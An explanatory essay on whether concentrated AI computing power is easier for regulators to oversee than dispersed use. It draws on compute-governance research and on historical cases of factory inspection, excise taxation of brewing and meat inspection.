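# Whether Concentrated AI Computing Power Is Easier to Oversee than Dispersed Use

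## What does it mean for AI computing power to be concentrated, and what must an overseer be able to do?

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of the compute behind the strongest models sits in large data centers, and a handful of companies own most of it. A few enormous buildings ought to be easier for a government inspector, or anyone else who supervises AI, to watch than millions of ordinary computers. Inspectors in older industries often found that concentration made their work easier. The question is whether concentrated compute also makes AI oversight more tractable, that is, feasible at an acceptable cost. Whether concentration is a good thing is a separate question, because it could make oversight easier and still be harmful in other ways.

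Supervisors look to compute partly because the other inputs to AI are so hard to control. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name three technical inputs: data, algorithms (the procedures by which a model learns) and compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, which is very easy to copy. Chips are physical objects that take up space and draw power. Their owner can lock people out of them, and anyone with access can count them. Very few manufacturers make them. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom then worked at the AI developer OpenAI, conclude that compute is a particularly effective target for policy, though they disagree among themselves about which policies would be wise.

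### From chips to the cloud

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of AI. Analysts usually compare chips by converting them into "H100 equivalents", after Nvidia's H100. The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. Some laws attach duties to runs above a set size, called a compute threshold. Operators mount chips in servers, stack the servers in racks and join the racks with fast links to form a cluster, in which many AI chips work as one machine. The data center is the building that houses the cluster, along with its power supply, cooling and guards. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimates that a typical new data center has a capacity of about 20 megawatts, enough for about 16,000 H100s. Most data centers mainly host services unrelated to AI, such as websites, banking and video calls,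 and it can be hard to tell an AI cluster from a general-purpose one without knowing the hardware inside.

Training is the computation that uses data to produce a model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Each chip processes a slice of the data and shares its results with all the others, and then they update the model together. Mark Russinovich, a Microsoft technology chief, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow connection leaves the other chips idle. For this reason, training has tended to happen in one place.

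Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. Running one copy takes far less compute than training the model did, but a popular model runs in many copies. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training. The same clusters typically do both, so their workload, the job the chips are doing, can change without any visible change to the building.

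A cloud provider rents out the use of computers it operates. Customers send work over a network, never touch the chips and, as Pilz and Heim point out, usually do not know where the chips are. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI development ran on rented chips, and renting is a large part of why the word "concentrated" is ambiguous.

### Few of what?

Concentrated computing power can mean few sites, few owners, few chip suppliers, or few parties who decide what the chips run, and these meanings are easily confused. Suppliers are few. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones. Owners are few as well. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. It is less clear how concentrated the sites and the decisions about what the chips run are.

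Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models on several groups of 8,960 chips across multiple data centers, according to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Microsoft has linked a data center in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin with dedicated fiber so that the two can train one model together, and it plans to connect more. Microsoft says the supply of land and power makes it necessary to spread out work at this scale. In both cases, the computing power is spread across several buildings but remains within one company.

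The reverse case is one building with many tenants. In a colocation data center, one company supplies the building, power, cooling and guards, and other companies bring their own machines. Some of those tenants are cloud providers who rent the machines out again, so a single address can hold a building owner, a hardware owner and a user who have never met. The company that answers the door may know little about what the racks upstairs are computing. (Pilz and Heim's impression in 2023 was that large AI clusters mostly sat in data centers that the hardware's owner had also built, so the crowded building is probably less typical of AI than of computing in general.)

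A data center's owner and the company that decides what runs there can be different, even when one tenant rents the whole site. In May 2026 SpaceX, whose own AI models compete with Anthropic's Claude, leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts the site at 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, about fourteen times as many chips as a typical data center had in 2023. CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal* reported that SpaceX had moved its own training to a second site. Anthropic also has agreements for capacity with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, Fluidstack. An inspector at Colossus 1 would therefore find SpaceX's building running what Anthropic chooses, and would have to visit several other landlords to inspect the rest of the computing power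 Anthropic rents.

Computing power with few owners can still have many uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses much of its own for the systems that choose which posts and ads people see. Smaller developers, biology and robotics probably account for part of the remainder. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share, so fewer companies may come to decide how compute is used. At the end of 2025, though, an overseer could have known every large owner without knowing many of the people and companies using their compute.

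A country can have a data center on its own soil and still depend on a foreign company, and perhaps on that company's government, for real control over it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 data center projects outside the United States, some built and some only planned. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by investment value. These figures are rough, since the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36 percent of the total investment.

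### The overseer's four tasks

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, a study that draws on British environmental and fisheries enforcement, split the enforcement of rules into five tasks (detecting, responding, enforcing, assessing and modifying) and argue that each brings its own difficulties. For compute a plainer division will do. An overseer must be able to:

1. find the activity
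2. identify who is responsible for it
3. learn what they are doing
4. make them stop or change.

Sastry and colleagues use "visibility" for roughly the first three and "enforcement" for the last. They also include "allocation", which means steering compute toward some projects and away from others. The list here omits allocation because it has more to do with what a government wants from AI than with oversight.

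Separating these tasks is useful because an overseer can succeed at one and fail at the next. Baldwin and Black open with English sea fishing, where problems begin with the first task. Boats fish over a huge area and can land their catch at many points on the coast, and inspectors had money to check only a very small proportion of vessels and landings. The quota system therefore relied on fishermen to report their own catches, and they under-reported extensively.

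A large data center, by contrast, is hard to hide, because it can draw as much power as a city of 100,000 people and putting it underground would be expensive. But an observer outside can't tell whether its chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather. Responsibility can also be split between companies. At Colossus 1, SpaceX could presumably cut the power, while Anthropic chooses the models and knows what they are for, so an order to one company would not have the same effect as an order to the other. A small operator may be harder to find than a giant company but easier to close down, because the giant company can afford a long fight.

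Each kind of concentration should help with a different task. If there are few sites, the activity should be easier to find, and if there are few owners, an overseer has fewer people to contact. Having few decision-makers should help most with learning what is going on and getting it changed, since they know what is being done and choose whether to do it. Having few suppliers should let an overseer trace chips to their first buyers and perhaps block some sales, but a sales record is almost no help in learning what the buyer does with a chip three years later. These are only expectations, and concentration could easily turn out to help a great deal with finding the activity but hardly at all with stopping it.

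### Making models and running them

Dispersal can mean training models in many places (dispersed production) or running them in many places (dispersed use), and the two create quite different problems.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training that policy debates often conflate. In distributed training, a single coordinator trains one model across distant sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5. Decentralized training uses machines that many parties contribute, with no single party in control. The paper's closest example is INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model that contributors trained over the ordinary internet on machines on different continents, but as of 2025 no such project had operated entirely without a central organizer. The distinction matters for oversight because distributed training gives an overseer more sites to inspect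 but still one company to question, while full decentralization would leave no such company.

Dispersed use requires only a copy of a model's weights and suitable hardware to run it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and thieves may steal those of other models. Sastry and colleagues judge it extremely difficult to detect which computers are running a copy, because a single copy needs relatively little compute. They also doubt that the scale of a deployment is a good guide to its danger, since one copy could do widespread harm if it helped somebody design a new pathogen. They consider regulating every deployment neither feasible nor desirable, which is a large part of their case for monitoring development instead.

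As a partial counterargument, Kryś and colleagues note that running even an open-weight model at scale still takes specialized chips, typically in centralized clusters, and costs more than most people can pay. A service with millions of users therefore remains visible, unlike a copy on someone's own computer.

Production and use can be dispersed separately. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centers but kept the weights to itself, so production was dispersed by site while use was concentrated. A company that trains a model in one cluster and then publishes the weights does the reverse, and an overseer cannot monitor the published copies by inspecting that cluster.

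A well-run inspection of five companies should be compared with the real alternatives, which are overseeing many small operators or relying on other safeguards, rather than with no inspection or perfect knowledge. In most industries, the rules apply to the product, by restricting sales or making manufacturers liable for harm. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene in decentralized AI if it stays well behind the frontier and defensive technology is good enough. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing from compute rules altogether, and a summary of their paper by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge gives the graphics chip in a game console and the small academic cluster as examples. Exempting them may well be sensible, but it means relying on other safeguards for whatever people do with them.

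The comparison also has to include the breaches that each arrangement misses. In the fisheries case, auditors found it impossible to determine how many breaches went undetected. If the same is true of small AI operators, their official record could look cleaner than that of a heavily inspected giant only because nobody inspected them. But one missed breach at a giant may matter far more. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100s could simultaneously run dozens of training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. No single fishing boat took a comparable share of the catch. Governments faced an earlier version of this choice with textile mills and backroom workshops.

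## Why did factory inspection work in mills and fail in small workshops?

Britain limited working hours in cotton mills from 1802 and in small workshops from 1867. By the 1850s government inspectors were enforcing the mill law fairly well, but most towns later made little or no attempt to enforce the workshop law. Mills and workshops had much the same abuses (long hours, very young child workers, bad air) and were under broadly similar rules, so comparing them is a reasonable test of how concentration affects oversight.

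Hutchins and Harrison (1911), in *A History of Factory Legislation*, describe both the success in mills and the failure in workshops at length, but they were not neutral. They wanted every workroom in the country inspected, and the social reformers Sidney and Beatrice Webb helped them with the book. Much of their evidence comes from inspectors, who had their own reasons for asking for more powers.

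### Mills without inspectors

The Act of 1802 protected apprentices, most of them pauper children whom parishes had sent to the mills. It limited their working day to twelve hours and phased out night work. Sir Robert Peel, the mill owner who proposed it, said he had found gross mismanagement in his own factories and had no time to fix it himself. Owners had to register their mills every year, and local magistrates had to appoint two visitors for the mills in their area. The visitors could enter at any time.

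These overseers had large buildings to inspect, a register and a right of entry, but they achieved very little. Some did their duty, including one who reported sixteen apprentices in a bedroom he thought fit for eight. But nothing happened to justices who ignored the task, and in some districts people did not know that the Act existed. The inspection clause of the UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1833* attributes the failure partly to a lack of officers "whose special Duty it was" to enforce the law.

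Meanwhile the mills were moving into towns. The early ones ran on water power, often in remote valleys where owners could find few workers and took apprentices instead. Once steam engines came into general use in the first years of the nineteenth century, it made sense to build in towns, close to coal and labor. The town mills were larger and much more visible to the public. They also hired local children, who were not apprentices, so the limit on hours did not apply to them.

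In 1819 Parliament extended protection to all children in cotton mills, but it again left enforcement to the justices, some of whom owned mills. Parliament barred mill owners and their fathers and sons from hearing complaints in 1825, and extended the bar to their brothers in 1831. It also offered informers half the fine. But outsiders could not get into a mill to collect evidence, so the informer had to be a worker, and a worker who testified could not find another job in the district. Many workers were also implicated, because adult mill hands often employed the children themselves. In seventy Lancashire mills, they rather than the owner employed about half of the workers under eighteen.

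The record gives little support to the idea that large workplaces are easier to oversee because many people see what goes on there. Anderson, a former chief of the women inspectors, describes evidence that officials gave to a royal commission in 1891 and 1892, in her memoir *Women in the Factory*. Parliament had been regulating mills for ninety years by then, but the officials said women workers made practically none of the complaints that inspectors looked to for clues.

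### Four inspectors and a lit window

A commission of 1833 asked manufacturers how to make the law work, and they suggested full-time inspectors. The commissioners noted that the idea came mainly from owners who wanted their competitors' hours cut to match their own. Parliament appointed four inspectors for the whole country. They could enter any working mill by day or night, question people on oath, and order the owner to keep registers, which they could copy. They came from outside the district and owed nothing to the local owners.

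In 1840 one of the four, Leonard Horner, told a parliamentary committee that the twelve-hour limit for workers aged 13 to 18 was probably effective in nine mills out of ten. He was judging his own work, but the figure is easier to believe because he also said that the shorter day for children under 13 was impossible to enforce satisfactorily.

Horner explained the difference by saying that "the lights in the window will discover the one but not the other". A mill that ran late at night had to light its rooms, and rival owners noticed. But from the street, a child who had already worked too long looked like one who had just arrived. Of the overseer's tasks described earlier, the big building made it easy to find the activity but helped much less with seeing what went on inside.

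Mill owners had many ways to evade inspection. Inspectors relied on surgeons' certificates of age, so owners sent bigger children to the surgeon and then used the same certificates to employ smaller ones. In Glasgow, one boy regularly visited doctors to get certificates and sold them. The law also let young people work any twelve hours between 5:30 in the morning and 8:30 at night. Some owners staggered breaks so that the workers were never all in the room at once, and an inspector who asked about a missing child would be told she was at dinner.

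Parliament dealt with this by removing the flexibility. From 1844 young people and women had to eat at the same time, by a public clock, and the legal day for all protected workers began when the first of them started. Acts of 1850 and 1853 then fixed a "normal day", a set period no longer than the permitted hours plus meals. It applied to women, young people and, from 1853, children, while men could still work at any hour. Inspectors no longer had to reconstruct each protected worker's hours, because a woman or child at a machine outside the set period was there illegally. Penalties were a weak point for much of this time. Magistrates tended to reduce them, and people around Rochdale called the usual fine the "sovereign remedy", after the one-pound coin.

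So the hours law became properly enforceable only twenty years after the first inspectors started work, even though mills were large and easy to find.

### The line at fifty workers

In the 1860s a royal commission on children's employment investigated trades not yet covered by the factory law and repeatedly found the worst conditions in the smallest workplaces. The hosiery trade employed about 120,000 people, of whom only 4,063 came under the Factory Acts. Much of the remaining work was done in homes, where mothers kept small children stitching until eleven or twelve at night and pinned them to their knees to stop them falling over when they dozed. In Birmingham's metal trades, small masters employed children at younger ages and for longer hours than the large works did.

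The commissioners warned that regulating only the large works would reward the abuses in the small ones. They wanted the factory inspectors to cover both, and only reluctantly suggested using local authorities if the inspectors cost too much. The home secretary, Spencer Walpole, chose the local authorities. He told Parliament that workshops were so numerous and scattered that the factory inspectors could not possibly deal with them.

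In 1867, Parliament therefore placed works with fifty or more people under the factory inspectors and the Factory Acts. Smaller ones came under a lighter law, the *Workshop Regulation Act 1867*, which local authorities were to enforce. (Some trades, such as glass and tobacco, counted as factories at any size.) The bill had originally set the threshold at a hundred. Walpole accepted that the work was more or less the same on both sides of the line, so the threshold was a way to ration inspectors and did not reflect a difference in harm. Compute thresholds in AI law are similar, though they are based on the size of the computing job rather than the workforce.

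The workshop law left out nearly everything that the mill inspectors had learned to ask for. The occupier of a workshop did not have to report its existence, post the rules on the wall or keep a register of workers. A local officer could enter only with a justice's order, which lapsed after 48 hours. To grant one, the justice had to see reasonable cause to suspect a breach, which must have been hard to show for a room the officer had never been allowed to enter. Women and young people could work twelve hours, including meals, at any time between five in the morning and nine at night, so finding a girl at work at half past eight at night did not prove a breach. The factory inspectors could enter a workshop without an order, but they could not prosecute.

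Local authorities were also free to ignore the law, and most of them did. Manchester did not appoint its first medical officer of health until 1868. Councillors often owned workshops, and those who did not were reluctant to annoy voters who did. One manufacturer who sat on a local board told a factory inspector that the board had promised to dismiss any official who gave out information about workshops in the district. Sheffield, Paisley and Chichester refused to enforce the Act. Liverpool, Birmingham and Bristol took no steps even after the factory inspectors had offered to help. Hutchins and Harrison call the law a dead letter, based on both the inspectors' accounts and a list the House of Commons published in 1870 of the boroughs that had enforced it and those that had not.

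### One inspectorate for everything

In 1871 Parliament gave up on the local authorities and made the factory inspectors responsible for workshops. The inspectors had covered 30,000 places in 1867 and now had 110,000, many of them tiny and in out-of-the-way districts. The government added a grade of junior inspectors, but this was not enough. After inspectors had visited a workshop and explained the law, some years would pass before the next visit. The time they spent on workshops also left less for factories, and they soon complained of less regularity in nearly every factory they visited.

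In 1878 Parliament abandoned the fifty-worker line and, in most trades, defined a factory by its use of mechanical power. Ordinary workshops came under much the same rules as non-textile factories, but there were large exceptions for workshops that employed only adults and for families working at home. Under the UK Parliament's *Factory and Workshop Act 1878*, factories, unlike workshops, had to notify the inspector that they existed, and inspectors needed special authority to enter a dwelling. A workshop's category could also change when a single worker left. The factory inspector could enforce the sanitary rules in a room where twenty men and women worked with one girl of seventeen. If the girl left, that duty passed to the local authority, which might not know the workshop existed.

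In 1888 the medical journal the *Lancet* published a report on tailoring workshops in Liverpool and Manchester, and the mayor of Manchester ordered a check. The city's inspectors found 129 workshops in the district they visited. Only 56 were on the register, and all or most of the other 73 should have been. The mayor remarked that nobody seemed to know where the sanitary inspector's duty stopped and the factory inspector's began. A single district searched after a newspaper scandal can't give a national rate, but more than half of its workshops were missing from the register seventeen years after factory inspectors became responsible for workshops.

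### Asking the employer for a list

Inspectors told a House of Lords committee in the late 1880s that they came across home workshops largely by chance. They proposed tracing the workshops through the firms that gave them work. Much of the work done in back rooms came from factories, shops and contractors, which must have known whom they had given it to.

In 1891 Parliament required all workshop occupiers to notify the inspector, and required employers in trades named by the home secretary to keep lists of their out-workers, who did the firm's work elsewhere, usually at home. From 1895 employers had to send these lists to the factory inspectors twice a year. The list requirement applied to fairly few, visible firms so that the authorities could reach many hidden workplaces. Plans to make cloud providers identify their customers rest on a similar idea.

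Employers' lists of out-workers helped inspectors find them. The Industrial Law Committee's *Legislation Affecting the Conditions of Employment* (1900), a paper by a factory inspector, reports that 483 employers in the Manchester district listed 4,307 out-workers, or about nine per firm. The number of workshops on the national register also rose, from 86,915 in 1893 to 122,274 in 1897, and the paper attributes part of the rise to the discovery of old workshops that nobody had reported. By then there were about 110 inspectors for some 200,000 factories and workshops, or more than 1,800 per inspector.

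The lists, however, went to the factory inspectors, who did not have to pass them on to the local authorities responsible for sanitary conditions in the homes. A local officer who wanted the names had to go round the factories twice a year and copy them. In London even that was nearly useless, because out-workers usually lived in a different district from their employer. Islington voluntarily forwarded its lists to other districts, but few of them sent lists in return. Parliament corrected this only in 1901, when it required employers to send the lists to the local councils as well and the councils to exchange them. Some employers never sent complete lists. Women who worked for several firms were listed more than once, which made the national totals hard to interpret. In their 1911 edition, Hutchins and Harrison report great progress in the more public-spirited towns and very little in many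 small ones.

Knowing a workshop's address also did not tell inspectors what happened there after dark. The 1895 Act forbade employers to send work home with women and young people who had already done a full day in the workshop. The Industrial Law Committee paper describes an inspector's attempt to enforce this in Leeds. She stopped two girls who were carrying large bundles, but every detail they gave her turned out to be false. She waited outside another workshop that regularly sent work home, but the workers came out empty-handed and the work was delivered to them later in the evening. She eventually collected enough evidence to charge two employers. One paid the full penalty, but the other shut his workshop and disappeared before anyone could serve the summons. A small operator can therefore escape a penalty by closing down himself, which qualifies the idea that small operators are easier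 to close down than large ones.

Parliament had also tried to make firms responsible for conditions in the outside workrooms they used. Under another section of the 1895 Act, an employer who kept sending work to unhealthy premises after a month's warning could be fined up to £10. But the section applied only where conditions endangered the surrounding district as well as the workers, and as of 1900 inspectors had found no case that qualified.

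### How much of this was due to size?

The town of Leek suggests that dispersal alone does not explain why inspection failed in small workshops. Its police commissioners appointed a Mr. Farrow as inspector of workshops under the weak law of 1867. He sent the factory inspector a report every month and accounted for the school attendance of every child in the town's workshops. The commissioners kept him on until 1876, five years after the duty had passed to someone else. Nottingham got good results with a police detective, and Leicester and Stafford also made a serious effort. These towns had the same small rooms and the same weak powers as Sheffield. The early mills were large and had a register and visitors with a right of entry, yet the law there was close to worthless for thirty years. Having someone whose job was to enforce the law seems to have mattered at least as much as the size of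 the workplace.

Size still mattered. Leek had an officer for a single town, and repeating its success across the country would have required hundreds of willing councils. Local interests had obstructed both laws, because mill owners sat as justices and workshop owners later sat on councils. For the mills, Parliament could bypass them by appointing four outside inspectors and a modest number of assistants. When it tried the same with workshops in 1871, the inspectors did not have enough time to cover them. Concentration made it practical to take enforcement away from people with a stake in its failure, which is probably the best argument for concentration that the British case offers.

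Inspection also worked better in the mills partly because some owners wanted the rules enforced. By 1819 the large steam mills had begun to improve without much help from the law, and the son of Richard Arkwright, the pioneer of mechanized spinning, ran his on better terms than Parliament was about to require. Large owners asked for tougher enforcement because shorter hours cost them little if their smaller competitors had to keep them too. But when inspectors pressed them in the 1850s to fence dangerous machinery, owners formed a national association to resist. An overseer of a few big firms should therefore expect to have an easier time enforcing rules that the firms can already meet.

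Mills also came under the law first partly because people could see them. Conditions in mills in the 1810s were bad, but evidence given to Peel's parliamentary committee suggests they were often worse elsewhere. Handloom weavers worked in cellars that one witness thought damper and stuffier than any factory he knew. They might do nothing on Monday and then work their children for fifteen or sixteen hours on Friday. In 1801 a court convicted a man who kept sixteen apprentices at embroidery with only two beds to share, but the Act of 1802 did not cover trades like his. Hutchins and Harrison concede that Parliament gave mill owners a real grievance by singling them out. A century after the Act, Sidney Webb wrote in the preface to their book that London's needlework trade was in roughly the same state as the Lancashire cotton trade in 1802.

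Because of this selection, the mills' long record of inspections and prosecutions shows where the state sent inspectors, but it is not evidence that the worst harm happened there. Likewise, a regulator who starts with the biggest data centers because they are the easiest to oversee will need a separate reason to think they are also the most dangerous.

It is harder to say whether the line at fifty workers gave small masters an advantage or pushed work out of factories. Hutchins and Harrison think the advantage was obvious, since a master with forty workers could ignore rules that bound a competitor with sixty. Factory inspectors complained of neighboring firms in this position, and the commissioners of the 1860s had predicted the advantage. But this evidence doesn't include a count of firms that stayed below fifty on purpose, or of customers who moved to smaller suppliers. The line lasted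 only eleven years, and for the last seven the same inspectors covered firms on both sides of it, so an effect had little time to show.

The evidence on work moving into homes is a little better, but mixed. Hutchins and Harrison accept that in unskilled trades factory law tended to some extent to drive work into homes, where fewer rules applied, and they call this one of the best arguments against regulation. In skilled trades, employers preferred regular workers on the premises. Several large employers in Bristol and Gloucester told Harrison that they had stopped giving work out because keeping lists of out-workers was a nuisance. The Industrial Law Committee paper includes reports from the late 1890s of changes in both directions. In Wales, the number of out-workers in the clothing trade was growing, but some older firms had built more workrooms and cut their lists. Around Norwich, many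 employers had stopped sending work home with their staff for fear of prosecution, while some workers had started taking it home because young people could no longer do overtime at the workshop.

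## Why are a few large producers easier to tax and inspect than many small ones?

Tax collectors have much the same problem as factory inspectors, and economists have studied the collectors' problem more closely. Any collector would rather deal with fifty breweries than with 50,000 alehouses that brew their own beer, partly because of the travel. An officer who can visit four premises a day needs less than three weeks to visit fifty, but about fifty years to visit 50,000. A large works also has vats and furnaces that are too large to move or hide. It needs written accounts, because no owner can remember what he owes to 500 people. Those people know what goes on there, and any of them might talk. It also owns things that a court can seize, so its owner is less likely to vanish before the summons arrives, as the Leeds employer did.

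Eighteenth-century England offers a rough test of how much fixed equipment matters, because two services collected similar taxes in different places. *Policing the Ports* (Sweeting, 2018) explains that the Excise mostly taxed goods in breweries, tanneries and warehouses, while the Customs taxed goods on ships. A captain could avoid the duty by unloading on a beach, and the Customs' armed boats and mounted officers had limited success against large smuggling gangs. The Excise raised the largest share of government revenue from 1710 until the introduction of income tax in 1799.

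But the Excise was also much better run. It tested recruits in mathematics, paid them wages instead of fees, and moved them between districts before they could make friends with the people they taxed. The Customs was known for senior officials who drew a salary without turning up for work. It also looked less effective than it was, because it legally refunded much of what it collected when merchants re-exported their goods. Comparing ports within the Customs avoids some of these problems and gives a similar result. Sweeting finds that large ports with industry nearby were easier to tax and needed fewer staff, while officers on the south coast spent much of their time chasing smugglers.

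### Why it is hard to keep a secret in a large firm

Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015) note in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* that most people in rich countries pay the tax they owe, even though governments audit few taxpayers and impose light fines. The usual explanation is that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reports their income. In the United States, people evade tax on 56 percent of income subject to little or no third-party reporting, but on less than 5 percent of income subject to substantial reporting.

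This doesn't explain why the reports are honest, because an employer and its employees could agree to report false wages and share the tax they saved. In a model by Kleven and colleagues of when such an agreement would hold, the firm keeps true records because it can't run without them, and every employee knows that the reported figures are false. The tax office finds out only if somebody inside reveals the records, whether from a grudge, a bad conscience or carelessness. If each of $N$ employees does so with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the fraud stays hidden with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$.

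As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each employee has a 1 percent chance of revealing the records. In a firm of 5 people, the probability that the records stay secret is $0.99^5$, or about 95 percent. In a firm of 500, it is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 percent.

The size of the fine matters less than one might expect. A firm that is caught pays the missing tax plus a fine, which the model sets at $\theta$ times that tax. Evasion therefore pays only while

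$$(1-\varepsilon)^N > \frac{\theta}{1+\theta}.$$

With the same 1 percent chance and a fine equal to the tax, evasion stops paying once the firm has 69 employees. If the fine is only a tenth of the tax, evasion stops paying at 239 employees. A large firm is almost certain to be caught, so even a small fine deters it.

Rewards for informers make large frauds even harder to sustain. If the government pays an informer 10 percent of whatever it recovers, people who know about a fraud will stay quiet only if their own share is worth at least that much. At most ten people can each get a tenth, so someone will report a fraud that more than ten people know about. In the model, a firm therefore has to stay small to keep cheating, which Kleven and colleagues think may help explain why developing countries have so few medium-sized firms.

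The argument's weak point is its assumption that employees act independently. All 500 may keep quiet if they fear the same manager or would lose their jobs if the firm collapsed. In the extreme case where they either all talk or all stay silent, the secret has a 99 percent chance of surviving, however many employees there are. Size also makes little difference when each person's chance of talking is close to zero, which criminal gangs achieve with threats. Fear of losing their jobs may also explain why women in the textile mills so rarely complained to inspectors.

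$N$ also includes only the people who know about the evasion. Kleven and colleagues point out that large companies that evade tax mostly use illegal shelters, which a few key accountants understand. A company with 10,000 employees and five such accountants has an $N$ of five, and it has a strong incentive to keep that number small. It can also hand some of its work, such as cleaning, to small contractors who keep no proper books.

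Random audits of 1,650 Danish firms in 2007 fit the model fairly well. Auditors found that firms with no employees had evaded tax equal to 4.7 percent of their revenue, and the rate fell steeply as firms got larger. The true rate for the smallest firms is probably much higher, because auditors can't find sales that nobody wrote down. They may also have missed some evasion arranged by large firms' accountants. Large firms differ in other ways too, such as borrowing from banks and trading with companies that keep their own records, and Kleven and colleagues accept that separating these effects from size would take further research.

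### Beer

English kings and parliaments took steps to concentrate brewing. In 1637 Charles I ordered alehouses and taverns to buy their beer from common brewers, who brewed for the wholesale trade. Unger (2022) says in *Beer and Taxes* that the order was meant to make beer easier to monitor and therefore to tax. Parliament created a national excise on beer in 1643 to pay for its side of the Civil War. Ten years later the government moved the tax from the sale of beer to its production, which reduced evasion.

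Nye (2009), in *Political Economy of Anglo-French Trade, 1689-1899*, finds that increases in the beer excise raised only modest sums in the seventeenth century because evasion was widespread, but that in the eighteenth century the government collected what it charged. By then the state limited entry into wholesale brewing and the retail trade, and high tariffs kept out cheap French wine. Brewers had good reason to cooperate because they could pass much of the tax on to drinkers, who had few alternatives. Nye's *Brewing Nation* describes the controls that restricted competition as a way to make taxation and oversight easier.

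Between 1788 and 1792, alcohol and its ingredients brought in about 40 percent of the revenue from Britain's major taxes, counting customs duties on imported wine and spirits. Domestic drink and its ingredients alone brought in just under 29 percent.

London had big brewers long before the excise, so the state did not create them in order to tax them. *Industrial brewing in early modern London* measures concentration from a levy that the brewers' company raised from its members in 1593, in proportion to the malt they used. Eleven of the 79 brewers accounted for about 42 percent of the malt. In 1748, the top twelve of London's 158 common brewers made almost exactly the same share of the city's beer. Some breweries were already producing 30,000 barrels a year by about 1600. The government taxed the trade because it was concentrated and then protected it from competition, which reinforced the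 concentration.

Those early large brewers were not easy to tax, either. In about 1617, a man named Christopher Smyth bought the right to collect a levy on the malt that London's brewers used. He accused more than a hundred brewers, including some of the largest, of hiding their output or refusing to open their books. One said he could not remember exactly how much malt he had used, but as best he could recall it was 1,062 quarters. Another said he knew nothing about it because the brewhouse was his wife's business.

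*An Essay upon Excising several Branches that have hitherto Escaped the Duty*, a pamphlet addressed to Parliament some time after the introduction of the malt tax, claims that the great brewers employed strong men to carry out untaxed beer, up to twenty or thirty barrels in a night, while lookouts watched for the gaugers, the excise officers who measured it. The writer was pleading for the small brewers and wanted an extra tax on anyone who made more than eighty barrels of ale a week, so the details may be exaggerated. But if even part of the account is true, the employees whom Kleven and colleagues treat as potential informers were helping with the fraud.

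As a remedy, the pamphlet also proposes measuring the wet grain left in the tub after brewing. A given amount of malt makes a predictable amount of beer, so measuring the grain would reveal any missing barrels. This check does not need an informer, but it is possible only because beer is a physical product and brewing it leaves a bulky residue.

The excise was working by 1750 even though many small brewers remained, which is another reason to doubt that concentration alone made the tax effective. About 50,000 publicans still brewed their own ale that year, more than in 1700, and Unger puts London's share of the strong beer made in England and Wales at only about a quarter. The excise's administration had been poor in the years after 1688 but improved greatly in the first two decades of the eighteenth century. Better officers probably explain a good part of the excise's success, as they did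 in the mills.

Holland's brewing trade was also concentrated, and Unger thinks the authorities there watched it more closely than the English did. But watching the brewers closely couldn't stop their customers from giving up beer. The province's average yearly revenue from beer fell from 2.1 million guilders in the 1650s to about 450,000 in the 1780s, because people had switched to gin, coffee and tea. Holland made up the money by taxing other things.

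### Meat

Louisiana went further than the English crown and put a whole trade in one place. In the 1860s the butchers of New Orleans slaughtered animals in many parts of the city, and some dumped the remains in the Mississippi upstream of the pipes that supplied drinking water. In 1869 the state gave one company a 25-year monopoly on slaughterhouses in and around the city. The company had to build a large central slaughterhouse and admit any butcher who paid a fixed fee. An officer appointed by the governor would inspect the animals before slaughter.

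The butchers sued, and in the *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873) the US Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. In his dissent, Justice Stephen Field did not object to moving the slaughterhouses downstream or inspecting the animals. He argued that neither required a monopoly, because if one company could slaughter safely below the city, others could do so under the same inspection. In his view, the state had used a health argument for having few sites to justify having a single owner. Opponents accused the company's backers of bribing legislators to pass the law. Louisiana's constitution of 1879 abolished the monopoly.

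Refrigerated railcars concentrated meatpacking in a few Chicago companies, which could slaughter cattle centrally and ship the beef across the country. Gary Libecap, in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection and Antitrust* (1992), argues that local butchers who were losing business encouraged fears that this beef came from diseased animals. Several European governments had also banned American pork because of a parasite. The packers needed someone trustworthy to vouch for their meat, and in 1891 Congress provided for federal inspection of animals whose meat would be shipped to other states or abroad.

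The government had inspectors inside some of the largest food plants in the world for fifteen years before Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* made those plants notorious. In 1906, President Theodore Roosevelt sent two investigators, Charles Neill and James Reynolds, to Chicago. They described filthy workrooms where men shoveled meat off dirty floors, but they thought the inspection of carcasses was careful. The inspectors' legal powers largely ended there, so they had little say over how the plants turned the meat into sausages or canned food. Congress extended inspection to processing and hygiene that same year.

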